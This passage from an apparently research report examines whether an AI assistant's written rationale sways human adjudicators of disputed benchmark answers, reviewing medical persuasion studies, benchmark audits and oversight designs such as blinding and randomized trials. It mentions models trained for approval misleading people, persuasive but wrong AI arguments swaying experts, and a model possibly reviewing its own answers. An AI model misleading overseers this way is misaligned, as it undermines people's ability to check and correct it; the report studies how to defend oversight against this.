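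Three minutes is very little time to check an answer against a text of about 5,000 tokens, and an adjudicator would normally have longer. The models were also far weaker than current ones. In a separate test, models rewarded for correct answers misled people much less often, so the problem came from rewarding approval rather than from training itself.

### Do experts resist wrong arguments?

Nearly all the people in these experiments lacked expertise in the questions they judged, but adjudicators are usually specialists. Expertise seems to help. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin-diagnosis experiments in which lay people deferred too readily to AI explanations, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

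But wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. These suggestions came without arguments, however, and the researchers had made the first ten correct to build trust. An adjudicator's file would not normally include such a series of correct answers.

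Raters can also benefit less from the assistant as they become more skilled. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment after the raters had gained more practice, unassisted accuracy across all sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. On the sentences where the assistant was least confident, its evidence no longer helped significantly, and its full output, including its verdict and confidence score, made the raters less accurate than they were alone.

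Radiologists did benefit from AI reasoning in a randomized experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI help. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

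The radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation. The reasoning also didn't seem to make wrong diagnoses more convincing. Radiologists who read it gave the AI's wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, compared with 25.0% to 30.6% in the group with little or no explanation. Those who saw the list of alternatives did worst, with 63.3% to 80.0% of them giving the AI's first choice when it was wrong.

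This is the best evidence that experts can use an AI's reasoning well, but part of the gain may have come from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%). When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage, though that comparison also drops some of the cases in which the format could have mattered most. The reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis in only four cases, so the 30.4% figure depends heavily on what those four were.

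### The closest match to expert adjudication

The experiment most like adjudication is in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience since residency, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After committing to an answer, they saw the answer of an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

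Like an adjudicator, each physician had to choose between a qualified person's answer and a rival answer from an AI, with evidence attached. The results were:

- In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. The physicians corrected their answer in 110 of these, or 64.3%.
- In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians gave up their right answer in 17 of these, or 35.4%.

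Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 of the 46 physicians improving and only one getting worse. But this gain depended on CORA being right in 171 of the 219 disagreements (78%), which weakens it as evidence for showing experts the AI's arguments.

The same behavior would do harm in the 1,000-question example. Without the rationale, the illustrative adjudicators wrongly uphold the key in 24 disputes and rightly uphold it in 162. If they then read the assistant's case and changed their minds as often as the physicians did, they would correct about 15 of the 24 mistakes but abandon about 57 of the 162 correct verdicts. Their accuracy on the disputes would fall from 84% to 68%, and the overseer's score would rise to about 89%. The 35.4% rate used to estimate the abandoned verdicts is imprecise because it comes from only 48 decisions, but even at the lower end of its 95% confidence interval,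 the adjudicators would abandon about 35 correct verdicts.

The cited passages made a large difference to whether physicians changed their minds:

| | Physician saw support in at least one passage | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Gave up a right answer for a wrong one | 15 of 23 (65.2%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

Physicians almost always rejected wrong answers when they saw no support for them, but usually accepted them when they thought they saw support. No passage could have established a wrong answer, but Chanda and colleagues think a passage on the right disease or drug can look like proof without containing the fact that settles the question. The minus sign that GPT-5.6-Sol took from a correct physics paper could mislead an adjudicator in the same way.

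The passages may not have caused all of this difference. The physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer plausible may have been quicker to see support for it. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some corrections might have happened anyway.

CORA also gave only an answer and its sources, with no written rationale. A rationale might have made the answers more convincing, or it might have exposed the mistakes in them. The physicians worked through all 16 questions in an estimated 20 to 30 minutes and were told not to look anything up, while an adjudicator could spend an hour on a single dispute and consult any useful sources.

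The most important difference between these experiments and adjudication is what people could weigh against the AI's argument. The physicians had only their own first answer, and the lay readers in the other experiments had at most a second argument, also written by an AI. An adjudicator would see a rival answer from another expert, perhaps with an explanation. Knowing that the key came from an expert could help adjudicators resist a wrong rationale, which would lower b, but it could also make them defend a faulty key against a correct rationale, which would lower a. None of these experiments measured either effect.

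## What audits of disputed answers found with and without the AI's analysis in view

In 2025 and 2026, several teams re-judged contested entries in real answer keys. Unlike people in most of the persuasion experiments, their reviewers could weigh an expert's answer against an AI's. Some reviewers read an AI's analysis before they decided, some read it after forming a first opinion, and others never saw it. Most of the teams were testing AI models without a human overseer, so their disputes were between a model and the key.

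### Physics answers reviewed alongside an AI's opinion

Ansari and colleagues, whose audit included the question about the four stars, wanted to know why strong AI models scored poorly on physics benchmarks. They ran GPT-5.6-Sol on 502 questions from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. The benchmarks' grading software accepted 252 of the model's answers and rejected the other 250. Physics PhD students then reviewed the rejected answers.

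Each student saw the question, the reference solution, the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI. The student then chose one of three explanations:

- **Benchmark error:** the question or its reference solution is defective.
- **Grader error:** the question and solution are sound and the model's answer is right, but the software marked it wrong.
- **Model error:** the question and solution are sound, and the model's answer is wrong.

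The final tally was 143 benchmark errors, 95 grader errors and 12 model errors. By this count, the model was at fault in fewer than one in twenty of the answers marked wrong.

Readers can confirm many of the grader errors themselves. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls, each of weight P. The reference answer is √6P/18 and the model's was P/(3√6). Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the reference answer. Both are correct, so the key needed no change, but PHYBench's software gave the model no credit because it compares how expressions are written.

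Identifying the benchmark errors depends more on the reviewers' judgment. Some errors are clear. For example, one PRISM-Physics question offers three possible answers for how long an electron takes to reach a detector, but gives no distance or speed. In other cases, reviewers had to decide whether a physicist could have worked out an unstated assumption.

Reviewers used the "benchmark error" label whenever the question or solution was defective, even if the model's answer was also wrong. The model was therefore right and the key wrong in at most 143 disputes. Ansari and colleagues say that the model gave a correct solution in many of these cases.

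Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56 (29%). A third review settled each disagreement. In 34 of the 56, one student blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the grading software, so neither blamed the model. The other 22 disagreements were about whether the model had made a mistake.

Those 22 cases still matter because model errors were so rare. Reviewers attributed only 12 errors to the model, so the third reviews must have found it not at fault in at least 10 of the 22. If all 22 had found it at fault, the total would have been between 22 and 34, or 9% to 14% of the 250. The main finding would still hold, but the share of cases attributed to model error would be about two or three times as large.

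In 174 of 196 cases (89%), the two students agreed on whether the model was at fault. Because they nearly always judged the model not at fault, they would often have agreed by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was at most about 0.46 and could have been close to zero, depending on how many of the 12 model errors both had spotted.

Both students had also read the same preliminary review, so a persuasive mistake in it could have misled them both. The audit protocol doesn't name the AI that wrote these reviews. If it was GPT-5.6-Sol, the model under test, then it was helping to judge its own answers. The protocol didn't require students to record a verdict before reading the review, so nobody can tell how many verdicts the reviews changed.

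After their audit, Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 defective questions from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The score rose only because there were fewer questions. The model averaged about 95 correct answers out of 202 before the audit and about 91 out of 116 afterwards. Every deleted question was one that the model had failed in the audit run. No reviewer looked at the 104 questions it had passed, so any errors it shared with the answer key remain.

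On PHYBench, the improvement came mainly from better grading. Only 13 of the 100 questions were removed, while the average number of correct answers rose from 26.5 to about 78.5.

### Why the other two physics benchmarks are not a control group

Ansari and colleagues used a different procedure for CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, and CritPt, which covers research-level physics. Specialists reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and 56 of the 70 in CritPt, regardless of how the model had answered. They had to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution. CritPt's official solutions aren't public, so its reviewers solved the questions themselves.

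They found defects in 30 of the CMT-Benchmark questions and 21 of the CritPt questions, and attributed two errors to the model on the first benchmark and five on the second. Model errors therefore make up 7 of the 58 errors recorded here, or 12%, compared with 5% where reviewers had read an AI's preliminary review. It would be easy to conclude that the AI's review made people more lenient towards the model. But the two procedures differed in many other ways:

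| | Four benchmarks | CMT-Benchmark and CritPt |
|---|---|---|
| Questions reviewed | Only those the model had failed | Every selected question |
| Reviewers | PhD students, usually two per question | Specialists, one per question |
| First step | None specified | Outline an approach or solve the question |
| AI help | A preliminary review for every question | AI tools allowed |
| Defective questions | Removed | Repaired where possible |

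The percentages also measure different things. The 51 defects in the second group include defects in questions that the model may have answered as the author intended. Ansari and colleagues could not count grader errors for these benchmarks because they had no record of how the original graders marked each answer. Leaving grader errors out of the first group raises the model's share there from 5% to 8%, which removes nearly half the gap.

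The specialists could use AI tools as long as they checked the results independently, so some may have read as much AI analysis as the students did. A specialist who consulted GPT-5.6-Sol, the model being tested, would have brought its reasoning into the answer key.

This matters most for CritPt, where the reviewers' solutions became the new answer key. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against these solutions even before the reviewers repaired questions. The independent tester Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% on all 70 questions using the official solutions. Repairing the questions raised the score only to 87.5%. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in grading, and the software failures on PHYBench make this plausible. The model's score would also have risen if some reviewers relied on it when they wrote their solutions.

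Reviewers in the second group found many defects without an AI-written review of each question. They found defects in 60% of CMT-Benchmark questions, compared with 43% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic's separate audit of CritPt led experts to correct 31 questions. The preliminary reviews are therefore unlikely to be the main source of the defects found in these benchmarks.

### Two counts of broken coding tasks

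OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) describes an audit of the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro in which two groups of reviewers examined the same items. Each item gives an AI model a real software project and a feature to add. The model passes if its code passes a set of hidden tests, which serve as the answer key.

An automated filter examined all 731 public tasks and the models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways.

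In the first, AI agents investigated each task several times. They could read the project's files, run the tests and study how models had failed. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision, marking 200 tasks as broken.

In the second review, five experienced software engineers examined each task. They first formed their own opinion from the task description, the tests and the reference solution, and could then consult the AI's analysis. This review marked 249 tasks as broken.

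The researcher marked 49 fewer tasks as broken than the engineers did, whereas we would expect more if reading an AI's analysis mainly persuaded people to reject the key. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the AI's analysis, because one researcher read summaries while five engineers examined the tasks directly, and five people may notice more problems than one. The engineers also had access to the AI's analysis before they gave their final labels, so their count of 249 wasn't made without AI. Publishing the engineers' first opinions would show how many changed after they read the analysis.

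The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little of the requested feature, so that incomplete code can pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the AI-assisted review. Weak tests raise models' scores and overly strict tests lower them, so an audit that overlooks the weak ones will make models look more unfairly treated than they were. The gap might come from a weakness in the agents' analysis or from the engineers' greater readiness to report several problems in one task.

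Judging by the pass rates, it seems that either flaws that inflate scores are common or models often guess what a flawed task requires. The best model on SWE-Bench Pro had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so that model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. If the lower count of 200 is right, it must have passed at least 56.

AI also selected the tasks that people reviewed. Neither group reviewed the other 445, so the results don't show how many flaws the filter missed. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, which fits the two counts only if nearly all of the unflagged tasks are sound. If 5% of them were broken, the total would rise by about 22 tasks.

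### Three audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many subjects. Its selection process, described in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), made errors in the answer key more likely. Contributors could submit a short-answer question only if every AI model they tested it on failed to match the key, so a question with a wrong answer in the key passed whenever the models answered it correctly. Reviewers didn't have to verify a solution fully if this would take more than five minutes.

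Under such a rule, a small share of wrong answers can become a large one. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed on about 13,000 questions. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong answer in the key and all of these passed the rule, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%, before any human review.

FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), FutureHouse examined 321 text-only questions with its AI agent Crow and independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

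The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the more exact figure of 29%, which it says came from human review combined with AI-backed analysis. It is unclear whether the experts read Crow's findings before judging the answers, so the AI's influence on the result is unknown.

One of FutureHouse's examples shows that using an AI can also favor the answer key. The question asks how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable after it is opened in a sterile environment, and the key's answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert concluded that the one-hour limit applies to vials, and that staff should use an ampoule immediately. FutureHouse said the mistake likely came from a misleading presentation slide, and that AI research tools often repeat the key's answer because of the same slide. An adjudicator who relied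 on such a tool would probably have upheld the wrong answer.

Phan and colleagues later did their own review of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of them. Several experts took part, and the question writers could respond to objections. Phan and colleagues don't mention giving these experts an AI analysis.

Each audit gave one side of the dispute an advantage. FutureHouse's AI agent searched for published evidence, which can expose a wrong answer but may also count against a correct one based on unpublished research, and the exam includes questions of that kind on purpose. In the creators' review, the question writers could defend their answers, but nobody was assigned to argue for a model's answer. A writer who replies to a reviewer can correct a mistake or talk the reviewer out of a valid objection.

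The rule for counting disagreements also made a large difference. Counting a question as disputed if even one expert objected raised the rate from 18% to 25%. The creators consider this rule close to the one FutureHouse used, so the rule alone could account for 7 of the 11 percentage points between the two audits, although the questions and the definition of an error differed slightly.

If three experts review a correct answer and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one will object 14% of the time, but a majority will do so less than 1% of the time. Requiring a majority can also cause errors, because sometimes only one expert knows the decisive fact. Phan and colleagues recall cases in which a single reviewer found the evidence that confirmed an answer, such as a paper published decades earlier.

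Ansari and colleagues' physics audit gives a third estimate for part of the same exam. They found defects in 86 of 202 text-only physics questions (43%), without checking the questions that the model had passed. Phan and colleagues had estimated 15.4% for the public questions as a whole. The physics reviewers saw an AI's review but no reply from the question writers, and both could have raised the figure. But the reviewers also counted ambiguous wording and missing assumptions as defects, which could explain some of the gap, and physics may have had more faulty questions than other subjects.

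### Two studies that kept the AI's output from reviewers

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily people can get AI models to help with dangerous requests. It used an automated evaluator to decide whether each response gave real help. To check the evaluator, five experts labeled 600 responses, and one expert's label for each response served as the answer key.

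The evaluator disagreed with 84 of these labels. In 74 cases it had apparently missed a harmful response, and in 10 it had apparently raised a false alarm. Reviewers then judged all 84 again, seeing only the request and the response, not the evaluator's verdict or the first label.

| | Disagreements | Evaluator wrong | First label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent misses | 74 | 58 | 16 |
| Apparent false alarms | 10 | 8 | 2 |
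| Total | 84 | 66 | 18 |

The reviewers sided with the evaluator in 18 disputes, or 21%. It couldn't have persuaded them, because they had seen nothing it produced. The evaluator had also missed all five of the GPT-5.5 responses that the experts originally judged harmful, an apparent miss rate of 100%. The reviewers decided that none of the five met the standard for a harmful response, so none counted as a miss under the new labels.

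When Timm and colleagues then recalculated the evaluator's error rates, the share of harmful responses it missed fell from 28.5% to 23.6%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 2.9% to 2.3%. Only the disagreements got a second look, however, and blinding doesn't solve that problem. If a review of the other 516 responses had overturned 18 labels, or 3.5%, the evaluator's error count would have returned to 84. Some of those labels are probably wrong, because when two experts labeled the same responses, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.80, which implies that they disagreed on roughly one in ten.

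Baltay and colleagues avoided this problem in their knee X-ray study by having their blinded panel grade every image. Their study is also the only one of these audits that scored people working with an AI assistant. The assistant's benefit was statistically significant when measured against the public labels, but in the main analysis it was not significant when measured against the panel's grades.

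Most of the measured benefit had come from the 23 borderline images that the second comparison left out. Against the public labels, seeing the classifier's output changed students' answers as follows:

| Images | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 that the panel found borderline | 116 | 26 | +7.7 points |
| The other 27 | 68 | 33 | +2.5 points |

The classifier was trained on labels from the same public collection. On borderline knees, students may have learned from it how the collection's graders settled unclear cases rather than how to detect disease.

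Baltay and colleagues tested this by keeping all 50 images and changing only the labels. When they counted the borderline knees as healthy, the assistant's benefit almost vanished. When they counted them as arthritic, a small benefit remained but wasn't statistically significant. The measured benefit therefore depended on how the public labels split the borderline knees.

The panel's grades aren't a reliable standard either. The three readers' chance-corrected agreement before they met was only 0.38, even on the simple question of whether a knee showed osteoarthritis. Their grades were also higher on average than those in the public collection. They settled disagreements by discussion, and sometimes gave different final grades to images with the same three initial grades.

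The result also doesn't rule out a real benefit. A second test, which compared each student's scores with and without the assistant, found a significant improvement against the panel's grades (p = 0.037). Of the 27 remaining images, 21 showed osteoarthritis, so answering "osteoarthritis" every time would have scored 77.8%, nearly as much as the students did. When Baltay and colleagues gave healthy and arthritic knees equal weight, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.0%. Blinding kept the classifier from influencing the panel but didn't ensure that the panel's own judgments were reliable.

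### Why the audits cannot isolate the effect of the AI's analysis

The audits differ in much more than whether reviewers saw an AI's analysis:

| Audit | AI analysis seen before the verdict | Items reviewed | Findings against the key or its grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, four benchmarks (Ansari and colleagues) | Yes | Answers marked wrong | 238 of 250 |
| CMT-Benchmark and CritPt (Ansari and colleagues) | Optional | Every selected question | 51 of 106 |
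| SWE-Bench Pro, researcher (OpenAI) | Yes | Tasks flagged by AI | 200 of 286 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, engineers (OpenAI) | After a first opinion | Tasks flagged by AI | 249 of 286 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (FutureHouse) | Unclear | Text-only chemistry and biology | 29% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Phan and colleagues) | None mentioned | Biology, chemistry and health | 18%, or 25% with one dissenter |
| AI Security Leaderboard (Timm and colleagues) | No | Disagreements with the evaluator | 18 of 84 |
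| Knee X-rays (Baltay and colleagues) | No | Every image | 28 of 50 regraded |

Reviewers can side with an AI just as often when they haven't seen its output. In Li and colleagues' study of AI judges, described earlier, blinded reviewers agreed with the judges in 24 of 26 disputes on one benchmark. Comparing only the physics and security audits therefore doesn't establish that showing reviewers an AI's analysis makes them far more likely to side with it. The quality of the answer key and the skill of the AI can explain such differences in agreement without the analysis having influenced reviewers.

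A verdict can be correct even if the reviewer had seen the AI's output. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* (2026), experts who knew an AI's results still identified four high-risk mouth lesions that it had missed. The researchers take this as a sign that the experts made their own assessments, but acknowledge that knowing the results could have biased them. These four cases don't show how often the experts accepted the AI's mistakes.

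To measure the effect of the AI's analysis, researchers would have to give similar adjudicators the same disputes and randomly choose which of them read the analysis. None of these audits did so, and no study found so far has done so with adjudicators of a disputed answer key. Spitzer and colleagues randomly varied what radiologists saw, but those radiologists were diagnosing new cases, not ruling on another expert's answer.

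A few studies come closer to this comparison. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), AI models judged answers with and without seeing the answering model's reasoning. On average, the reasoning improved one of the study's two measures of judging and worsened the other. Since the judges were AI models, the result may not apply to people.

*Optical coherence tomography angiography for the detection of neovascular age-related macular degeneration* describes a plan for a more direct comparison. It is the protocol for a study of a scan that shows blood vessels in the eye. The researchers will prepare one reference standard without the scan and another with it, then compare the two to estimate incorporation bias. They will base their main results on the standard prepared without the scan. As with staged unblinding, the comparison should show the scan's influence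 on the experts, but not which diagnoses are right.

The closest example involving disputes and an AI's arguments comes from *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of software that matches patients to clinical trials. Five GPT-5 judges supplied the answer key for one set of cases, and a clinician checked a sample without seeing their answers. The clinician then reconsidered 15 disputed cases after reading the AI judges' reasoning, and kept their original verdict in only one. The reasoning may have revealed details the clinician had overlooked, or the clinician may have deferred to it. Having a second clinician reconsider the same 15 cases without the reasoning would have helped separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of a second look.

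## Ways to separate the AI from the adjudication, and what each costs

An assistant can influence an adjudicator through its answer, its arguments, the evidence it found, or the adjudicator's past experience of using it. No single precaution blocks all four, so researchers usually need several, and most precautions take away something the adjudicator could have used well.

### Adjudicators who have not used the assistant

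Someone who has worked with the assistant already has an opinion of it. After a run of good answers, an overseer may trust it too much when adjudicating, as the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study did after ten correct suggestions. Researchers can avoid this by recruiting adjudicators who took no part in the experiment and have never used the assistant, and by barring them from consulting it while they work.

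This leaves the assistant's output in the adjudicator's file and shrinks the pool of people to choose from. Jain and colleagues split their raters into ten groups so that nobody took part in more than one version of the experiment. Each group had only about 80 active raters, and the researchers got an average of 185 hours of rating per version instead of the 256 they wanted. Specialists are much harder to replace than the crowd workers in that experiment.

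### Withholding the rationale

The simplest file for the adjudicator contains the question and the two answers in random order, with no reasons for either. Researchers must remove the overseer's reasons as well as the assistant's, because the overseer may repeat what the assistant said. The adjudicator then can't be swayed by the assistant's argument, but still sees its answer if the overseer passed it on.

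Adjudicators can solve the question before they see either answer, so that neither influences their solution. In *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), engineering experts worked problems by hand before reading the reference solutions. Of the 504 results they could compare with the reference, 459 were within 1% of it. This works well for numerical answers, but when the answer is a paragraph, someone has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, and that person could be influenced too.

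The price is time, along with any errors in the key that adjudicators would have noticed only with the assistant's explanation.

### Hiding which answer came from the AI

Adjudicators may give an argument more or less credit because an AI wrote it, so researchers can hide who wrote each argument. For example, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source software to review 296 AI-written code changes along with some written by people, without telling them which were which.

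Readers may still recognize the AI's style. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) asked people to sort 300 articles into human-written and AI-generated. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing misclassified only one, even though an AI had paraphrased some articles to disguise them. Four people without that experience did little better than chance. Other studies also found that readers struggle. In one reviewed in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognized 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. Adjudicators who seldom use AI are therefore less likely to identify the source.

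A person could rewrite both arguments in the same plain format. That may hide the source from another person, but not from an AI that the adjudicator consults. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on stories that people had written in their own words from an AI's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the ideas as an AI's in 98% of the stories, and five other leading closed models did so in 30% to 80%. Technical arguments may be harder to attribute than stories, and a bare answer such as 2 − √2 has no style.

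Rewriting takes a specialist's time, and the rewriter may accidentally repair a bad argument or damage a good one. Hiding the source also removes evidence that an adjudicator who can't check every step could reasonably use, such as the fact that a leading expert on the subject wrote the key.

### Equally full arguments for both answers

If adjudicators read the assistant's rationale, researchers can also give them an equally thorough case for the answer key, so that the assistant doesn't gain an advantage from being the only side with an argument. Carro and colleagues gave each side three turns of at most 100 words and prepared every debate in both orders, in case readers favored the side that went first.

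*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that, overall, people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AIs than after hearing from a single AI adviser. Among people who doubted the scientific consensus, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% with a debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with one adviser, but chance could explain the difference between the two gains.

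Two cases of equal length may not be equally good. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that AI models argue more persuasively for positions they already believe. If the assistant writes both cases, its case for the key will probably be weaker. Whoever wrote the key could make that case instead, but they may be unavailable or argue it poorly. A full-length defense can also make an obviously wrong answer look reasonable, and adjudicators have twice as much to read.

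### Recording a verdict before the rationale and another after

Researchers can instead control when adjudicators read the rationale, much as some medical panels do with staged unblinding. The adjudicator records a verdict and a confidence level, reads the rationale, and then records a second verdict. Psychologists who study advice have long used this sequence, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls the Judge-Advisor System.

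Forensic scientists have a similar procedure called *linear sequential unmasking*, in which the examiner studies the evidence from the crime scene before seeing anything about the suspect. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI paid more attention to this order after it wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, an error that official investigators attributed partly to circular reasoning. An expanded version, described in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, ranks each piece of information by how biasing, objective and relevant it is. By those criteria, an adjudicator would read the question first, then the source documents, and the assistant's argument last.

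The rationale influences the second verdict but not the first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own percentage estimates from tissue images and then saw an AI's. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, whether this made their own better or worse.

The order in which people see information may not matter when the evidence is ambiguous. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants decided how people with a single gunshot wound had died. The participants changed their initial conclusions from the autopsy to fit the background information, and relied on that information more than on the autopsy, whichever they saw first.

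Researchers therefore need to decide in advance which verdict counts. The first is free of the AI's influence but misses any corrections its rationale might have prompted, while the second can include both. Either way, each dispute takes longer, and adjudicators may defend their first verdict simply because they have committed to it.

### Passing on evidence without the argument

Many rationales contain facts that a reader can confirm, such as a quotation, a calculation, or a value that breaks a formula. Researchers can pass these on without the assistant's reasoning or conclusion.

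This form of help worked best in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. Search results without the selected quotations made no significant difference, so selecting the quotations seems to have helped.

The assistant can still influence the verdict through what it selects. A list of accurate quotations can omit the one that matters, and the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study often saw support for a wrong answer in genuine passages. Asking the assistant for evidence on both sides helps, as does having adjudicators search for themselves. Someone also has to decide what counts as a checkable fact, and some disputes depend on reasoning that a list of facts cannot replace.

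### A different AI as the adjudicator's helper

An adjudicator who needs technical help could use an AI from another developer. The assistant then can't defend its own answers, but the second model may make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models come from the same developer or are individually accurate. A more accurate helper may therefore be less independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

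Even a correlation of 0.21 between the assistant's errors and the helper's matters. Suppose each is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors were unrelated, the helper would repeat 20% of the assistant's mistakes. With this correlation, it would repeat about 37%. An adjudicator who treats the helper's agreement as independent confirmation will be too confident. For the same reason, several helpers may give less protection than the same number of independent ones would.

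### Checks that do not depend on persuasion

An adjudicator can settle some disputes without judging an argument, by running a program, measuring a quantity or having software check a proof. The result doesn't depend on how well the assistant writes, but it settles only the question that was tested.

In the earlier dispute about a particle on a spring, an experiment could time the particle precisely but couldn't show what the question's author meant by "return".

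Software tests have the same limit. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests, even after METR allowed for how strict they were with human code. Some objections were only about style, but others were that the change didn't solve the problem or broke something else. Deterministic checks, such as recalculating the arithmetic, can also miss basic mistakes. When Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct final answers, their deterministic checks flagged none.

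Machine-checked proofs offer the greatest certainty. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, a small program called the kernel verifies every step. An accepted proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement matches the original question.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the standard theorem that every continuous function on a non-empty compact set attains its maximum. A compact set of real numbers is bounded and includes its edges. In the correct formal version, there is a point x where the function is at least as large as at every point y. If the order is reversed, then for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as large as at y. This looks similar but is trivial, because x can be y itself, and it holds even for functions that have no maximum. Lean would accept a proof of it, and an adjudicator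 who read the statement too quickly might think the theorem had been proved.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for such problems in five sets of Lean problems and their variants. Their software flagged 4,833 possible faults, and in 398 cases it proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample. Other faults were omissions. One problem asked for an inequality and the conditions under which its two sides are equal, but the formal version left out the conditions. Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 in the natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0.

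Errors of this kind are also common in formal descriptions of software. An audit in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) flagged 80 of 161 reference specifications as having bugs, and 21 of them were based on a misreading of the original description. AI translation doesn't remove the need for an expert. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reports that one leading translation system had a published accuracy of 97%, but only 67% when a Lean expert checked its work.

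If the assistant writes the formal statement, it decides what the proof will be about. Someone independent should write or approve the statement before anyone attempts a proof. That person must know both Lean and the subject. Many disputes in medicine or history have no formal version.

### A randomized trial of showing the rationale

Researchers who can't settle disputes this way need to know whether the assistant's rationale helps their adjudicators. They can find out with a randomized trial in which one group of adjudicators reads the rationale with each dispute and the other group reads the same file without it.

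Assigning each adjudicator to one arm is safer than switching them between arms, because an adjudicator who catches the assistant in a mistake may judge later disputes differently. Carro and colleagues went further and had each participant judge only one debate. That would be too expensive with specialists, so researchers should at least account for the correlation between verdicts by the same person. They can divide the disputes between the arms at random or, if they have the money, send every dispute to both.

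Both arms also need planted disputes. In some, the key should be wrong and the overseer's answer right, to measure the correct-overturn rate, a. In others, the key should be right, to measure the false-overturn rate, b. In the arm where adjudicators read rationales, each planted dispute should include a rationale that the assistant actually wrote for the overseer's answer. Adjudicators must not be able to tell which disputes are planted.

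Suppose each arm judges all 260 disputes from the 1,000-question example, along with 100 planted disputes of each kind:

| | Rationale withheld | Rationale shown |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, key wrong: overturned | 70 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Planted, key right: overturned | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
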